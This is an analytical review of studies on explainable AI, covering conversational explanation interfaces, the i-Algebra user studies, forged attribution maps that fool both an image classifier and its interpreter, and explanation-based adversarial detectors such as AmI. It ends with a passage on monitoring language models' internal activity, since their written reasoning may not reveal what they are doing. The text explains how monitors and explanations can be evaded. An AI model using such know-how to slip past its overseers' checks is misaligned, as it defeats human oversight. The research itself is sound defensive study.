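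Gaole He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats or a chat with a language model. Average accuracy ranged from 62% with advice alone to 67% with the basic scripted chat, but the differences were not significant. Every group's average was below the AI's 70%.

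The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the language model. The language-model group also had the poorest grasp of which features influenced the AI's answers, and took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the group without explanations. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that being able to explore gave people an illusion of understanding.

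A smaller study found no such harm, but no benefit from conversation either. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people forecast bicycle rentals with a deliberately weakened model. Everyone saw charts of how the model used each feature. Half could ask a chat assistant about the charts, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants' forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, with no difference between the groups. The results are preliminary. Everyone also practised with feedback on the true numbers, so the charts may not be why participants beat the model.

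*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Tong Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) also provides evidence in favour of interaction. (This Zhang works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and had no part in i-Algebra.) In the study, 120 people tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave the same labels to five pictures, so only their attribution maps differed. Half the participants then chatted about the maps with a human expert they believed was an AI, while the others spent 15 minutes reading. With maps from an interpreter called LIME, participants' accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.53 after the chat, and from 0.37 to 0.40 after reading.

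*Conversational Explanations* (Tong Zhang, Mengao Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 60 people, replaced the expert with a language model trained for the purpose. With maps from SHAP, an interpreter based on Shapley values, accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.80 in the group that used the trained model and from 0.44 to 0.48 in the group that read instead. Each of these groups had only five people, but the trained model also produced larger gains than reading with the other three interpreters.

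Both studies tested whether people could learn to read maps, because the researchers had picked pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible map. Nobody can make that selection in real debugging. But the follow-up does provide evidence, which i-Algebra lacked, that users want to know more. Of participants' 358 questions, 103 went beyond the explanation in front of them. One person asked for the kind of what-if analysis that i-Algebra offers: "What if some important or unique parts of the animal are blocked?"

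Interaction also helped in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), in which 125 people looked for errors in a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. They succeeded 73.5% of the time with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% of the time with three interactive formats. They were also a little faster with the interactive formats. These formats also added colours, summaries and a clearer layout, so the gain may not come from interaction alone.

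The task differs from i-Algebra's because a careful reader can find the error in the steps of a faulty solution, whereas an attribution map may contain no sign that the classifier is wrong.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and checked whether this helped to detect errors when the classifier's confidence was already known. Adding the measure raised the detection score by at most 0.011, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For one of their two networks, the link between a sensible-looking map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another.

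That casts doubt on the clue that i-Algebra's workers presumably relied on. It also suggests a simple alternative for the model-disagreement task, trusting whichever classifier is more confident. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well that rule would have done on their 50 photographs.

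## Spotting adversarial inputs when explanations can be forged

A sensible-looking map doesn't prove that the classifier is right, but researchers hoped that people could catch adversarial inputs by looking for odd maps. When a photograph of a truck is altered so that the classifier labels it "deer", its map often looks quite different from the map of the original. It might highlight patches of sky instead of the wheels, for example.

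In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020), Zhang and colleagues showed that an image can be altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while the explanation still looks normal. In the remaining i-Algebra study, the group tested whether people can catch such images when they see more than one explanation map.

### The prediction-interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues say explanations can be forged because a classifier's output and its explanation are partly independent, which they call the prediction-interpretation gap. If an explanation map fully described how the classifier arrived at "deer", an attacker could not change the label without also changing the map.

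To test how independent the label and the map are, the researchers tried to produce nonsensical combinations of the two. In one test, the map had to show a rectangle or circle at a random place in the picture. In another, it had to resemble the map of a picture from a third class. The classifier, ResNet50, still gave the intended wrong label at least 99% of the time. For three of the four interpreters, the map was also far closer to the random patch than to the picture's real map. The fourth, which uses gradients, was harder to steer. On a distance scale from 0 (identical maps) to 1, its maps were 0.10 from the patch and 0.16 from the real map.

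Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the gap exists because each interpreter captures only one aspect of the network:

- The gradient method measures how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel.
- CAM (class activation mapping) uses the activity in one of the network's last layers, but doesn't check how changes to the picture affect the prediction.
- MASK does the reverse. It looks for the parts of the picture that lower the score when noise replaces them, and ignores what happens inside the network.
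- RTS is a separate network that has learned to predict maps. Once trained, it no longer consults the classifier at all.

An attacker who wants a normal-looking map therefore only has to make the network behave normally in one respect. If so, a map forged for one interpreter should look wrong on another. The table shows how far the maps of altered images were from those of the clean originals. Each row is for the interpreter that produced the map, and each column is for the interpreter that the attack targeted.

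| Map produced by | Forged for gradient | Forged for CAM | Forged for MASK | Forged for RTS | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

A forged map is convincing on the interpreter it was made to fool, where its distance from the genuine map is 0.01 to 0.09. On other interpreters, it does about as badly as an ordinary attack that ignores explanations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that forgeries rarely transfer between interpreters.

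That is broadly right, though some forgeries partly carry over. In six of the twelve cross-pairs, the forged map is closer to the clean one than the ordinary attack's map is. Images forged for CAM carry over best, with distances on MASK and RTS about 60% of the ordinary attack's. In the gradient row, even an ordinary attack moves the map by only 0.10, so gradient maps are a weak signal of an attack.

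The table is consistent with the conjecture but does not prove it. Two interpreters could capture the same aspect of a network and still differ in enough small ways that an attack fitted closely to one would fail on the other.

### Two proposed defences

The first defence, based on the table, is to run several interpreters of different kinds and look for disagreement. This can work if forgeries made for one interpreter rarely work on another.

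Zhang and colleagues admit two problems with this, both of which they left for later work. First, interpreters often disagree about unaltered pictures too, so it is hard to combine their maps into a verdict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. A detector that flagged every disagreement would therefore raise false alarms constantly. Second, an attacker who knows about all the interpreters can try to fool them together. The transfer results don't cover this case, because each attack in the table targeted at most one interpreter.

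The second defence is to train the interpreter on clean images and forged versions of them, rewarding it for producing a different map for each. Zhang and colleagues tried this on RTS. Forged images whose maps had looked normal under the standard version now had clearly different maps, while the maps of clean images hardly changed.

Rewarding difference could produce an interpreter that reacts to signs of tampering without describing the classifier any better. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding random noise, rather than adversarial changes, to images. When the noise caused the classifier to make a mistake, the retrained interpreter's maps changed much more than the standard version's, so it had become more sensitive to the classifier's behaviour in general.

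They claim only that the method "potentially helps" against forgery, and they tested it on one interpreter, RTS. It would be hard to extend to the other three, which compute each map from the classifier and have no network of their own to train. i-Algebra's Shapley version is a formula, so it has nothing to retrain either.

### From several interpreters to several views

i-Algebra takes up the first defence in a modified form. *i-Algebra* describes the inspection of a suspect image from "multiple different interpretation perspectives", which should make it challenging for an attacker to evade detection in all of them. The perspectives come from the selection and projection operators. A user picks a layer, draws a window, looks at the map and tries again elsewhere.

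This is a significant change because the evidence from 2020 concerns interpreters that work on different principles, while i-Algebra applies a single principle to shortened networks and partly blanked pictures. Neither that evidence nor the table shows whether a forgery carries over from the full network to one cut at layer 4, which shares most of its weights.

The user chooses the windows after the attacker has finished, which gives the defender one advantage. A 224 × 224 pixel image, the size used in the 2020 experiments, contains about 635 million possible rectangles (25,200 × 25,200), and each can be combined with any of three layers. But neighbouring windows give similar maps, so an attacker wouldn't have to deal with each one separately.

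### The adversarial-input study

The user study used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 classes. Fifty were clean, and fifty were adversarial, altered to fool both ResNet50 and its interpreter. The two sets came from different photographs, so workers could not compare an altered photograph with its original. With i-Algebra, workers could ask for maps at layers 2, 3 and 4 and in windows of their choice.

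Accuracy was about 26% higher with i-Algebra than with fixed maps, probably a relative gain, as in the model-disagreement study. If so, accuracy with fixed maps was at most 0.70 / 1.26 = 0.56, because the chart's scale ends at 0.7. Guessing would give 0.50. Such low accuracy is unsurprising because the attack is designed to make the ordinary map look normal.

The average time per task went up from 60.45 to 303.54 seconds, a factor of five. The group considers this cost "well justified".

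Workers with i-Algebra had more views and also spent much longer looking, and no condition in the study separates the effects of the two. A rough calculation (not in the paper) suggests that the extra time alone doesn't explain the gain. Suppose that a worker with fixed maps is right 55% of the time, and that five such workers take about as long in total as one worker with i-Algebra. If the five make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 59% of the time, while a 26% relative gain over 55% gives 69%.

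Five people who look for a minute each might miss something that one person would notice in five minutes, such as faint noise in the photograph itself, which has nothing to do with the maps. The group could have checked this by asking some workers to spend five minutes on the ordinary map.

Workers could also do the task much more simply, by comparing the photograph with the label. ResNet50 labels 77.15% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. If all 50 attacks succeeded and a worker flagged every picture with a wrong label, the worker would catch all 50 adversarial inputs and clear about 39 of the 50 clean ones, for an accuracy of around 89%. Real workers wouldn't recognise every breed of dog in ImageNet, but most would notice a whale labelled as a rain barrel.

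Workers probably didn't see the labels, or they would have scored higher. This makes the task rather artificial, because an inspector with five minutes per picture could say what is in it. Maps would be more useful where the inspector can't do that, as in classifying skin lesions, a task on which Zhang and colleagues also tested forged explanations in 2020.

The study's most serious weakness is that the attack targeted only the full classifier and its ordinary map, not the shortened networks or the windows. The workers were therefore looking for signs of forgery in explanations the attacker had not tried to forge. Security researchers distinguish such tests from adaptive ones, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on reusing detectors across networks, repeats the standard warning that adaptive attacks can often bypass seemingly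 reliable detectors.

The study is decent evidence that extra views help against an attacker who doesn't expect them. It provides no evidence about an attacker who does, even though the group's argument for using many views depends on how hard it would be for that attacker to fool them all.

### A bound that requires the original

A mathematical result connects the two papers and at first seems to limit what a forger can do. Zhang and colleagues prove it for integrated gradients, an interpreter that adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. As with Shapley maps, the contributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property Sarpong and Commey call "completeness".

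Now let the baseline be the clean original instead of a black square. Suppose that the untouched truck has a "deer" score of 0.02 and the altered one has 0.98. The contributions of the altered pixels then satisfy

Σᵢ φᵢ(altered; original, *f*) = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

The contributions sum to 0.96, but some pixels may lower the "deer" score, so the absolute values sum to at least 0.96. For example, contributions of +1.20 and −0.24 sum to 0.96, but their absolute values sum to 1.44. The attacker can't change the score by a large amount without producing a large total attribution.

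In i-Algebra, this map is the first half of the anti-join of the altered picture and the original. Some of the paper's anti-join examples pair a correctly classified picture with an adversarial one, but workers in the adversarial-input study could use only layers and windows.

Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between the attacker's two aims of changing the prediction a lot and the explanation very little. They add that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack. The bound fixes the total but not how the attacker distributes it. A total of 0.96 spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture is about 0.00002 per pixel.

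The bound doesn't help an inspector who lacks the original picture, as the workers did. With a black baseline, the altered truck's "deer" map sums to 0.98 minus the baseline's score, and so does the map of a genuine deer photograph that scores 0.98. Using another clean truck as the baseline doesn't help either. If that truck scores 0.02 for "deer", the contributions sum to 0.96 for both the altered picture and the genuine deer.

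The bound doesn't require the ordinary map to change. That map explains the label "truck" before the attack and "deer" afterwards. If the classifier gives each label a score of 0.98 and the black square scores close to zero for both, the two maps have nearly equal sums and could look alike.

An inspector who did have the original would hardly need a map, since comparing the two files would reveal the alteration at once.

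### Explanation-based detection since then

AmI, short for "Attacks Meet Interpretability", was one of the detectors that had seemed promising. Tao and others presented it in 2018 for face recognition, and it needs no human inspector. AmI first finds the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then strengthens these neurons, weakens the others and runs the network again. If the answer changes, AmI flags the picture, on the theory that a correct answer should depend on recognisable features.

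Nicholas Carlini argued in 2019 that AmI fails against a strong standard attack. Tao and colleagues had reported that AmI caught between 85% and 98% of adversarial inputs, depending on the attack. When Ma and Ye retested it with the original code, data and default settings in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), it caught between 19% and 66%. One parameter controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons, and they could reproduce the published figures only by adjusting it separately for each attack. A defender can't do that without knowing which attack to expect.

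The original test set also contained no clean images, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. In Ma and Ye's own results, with the parameter at 5 instead of the default 60, AmI caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the face recogniser. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images on which the attack had failed and the recogniser's answer was still correct, a false-alarm rate of 92%. Ma and Ye present this setting as evidence that AmI can detect the attack Carlini used, but that is a generous reading because AmI flagged 93% of all the images. The i-Algebra study was better designed in this respect, since half of its images were clean.

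Ma and Ye also found that results differed between Windows, Mac and Linux. They checked only a few images, and the Linux test used different deep-learning software from the other two, so the operating system may not be the cause.

Similar methods are now also used to monitor language models for misbehaviour that can occur without anyone tampering with the input. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this work at the AI company Anthropic. People can monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but this becomes less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
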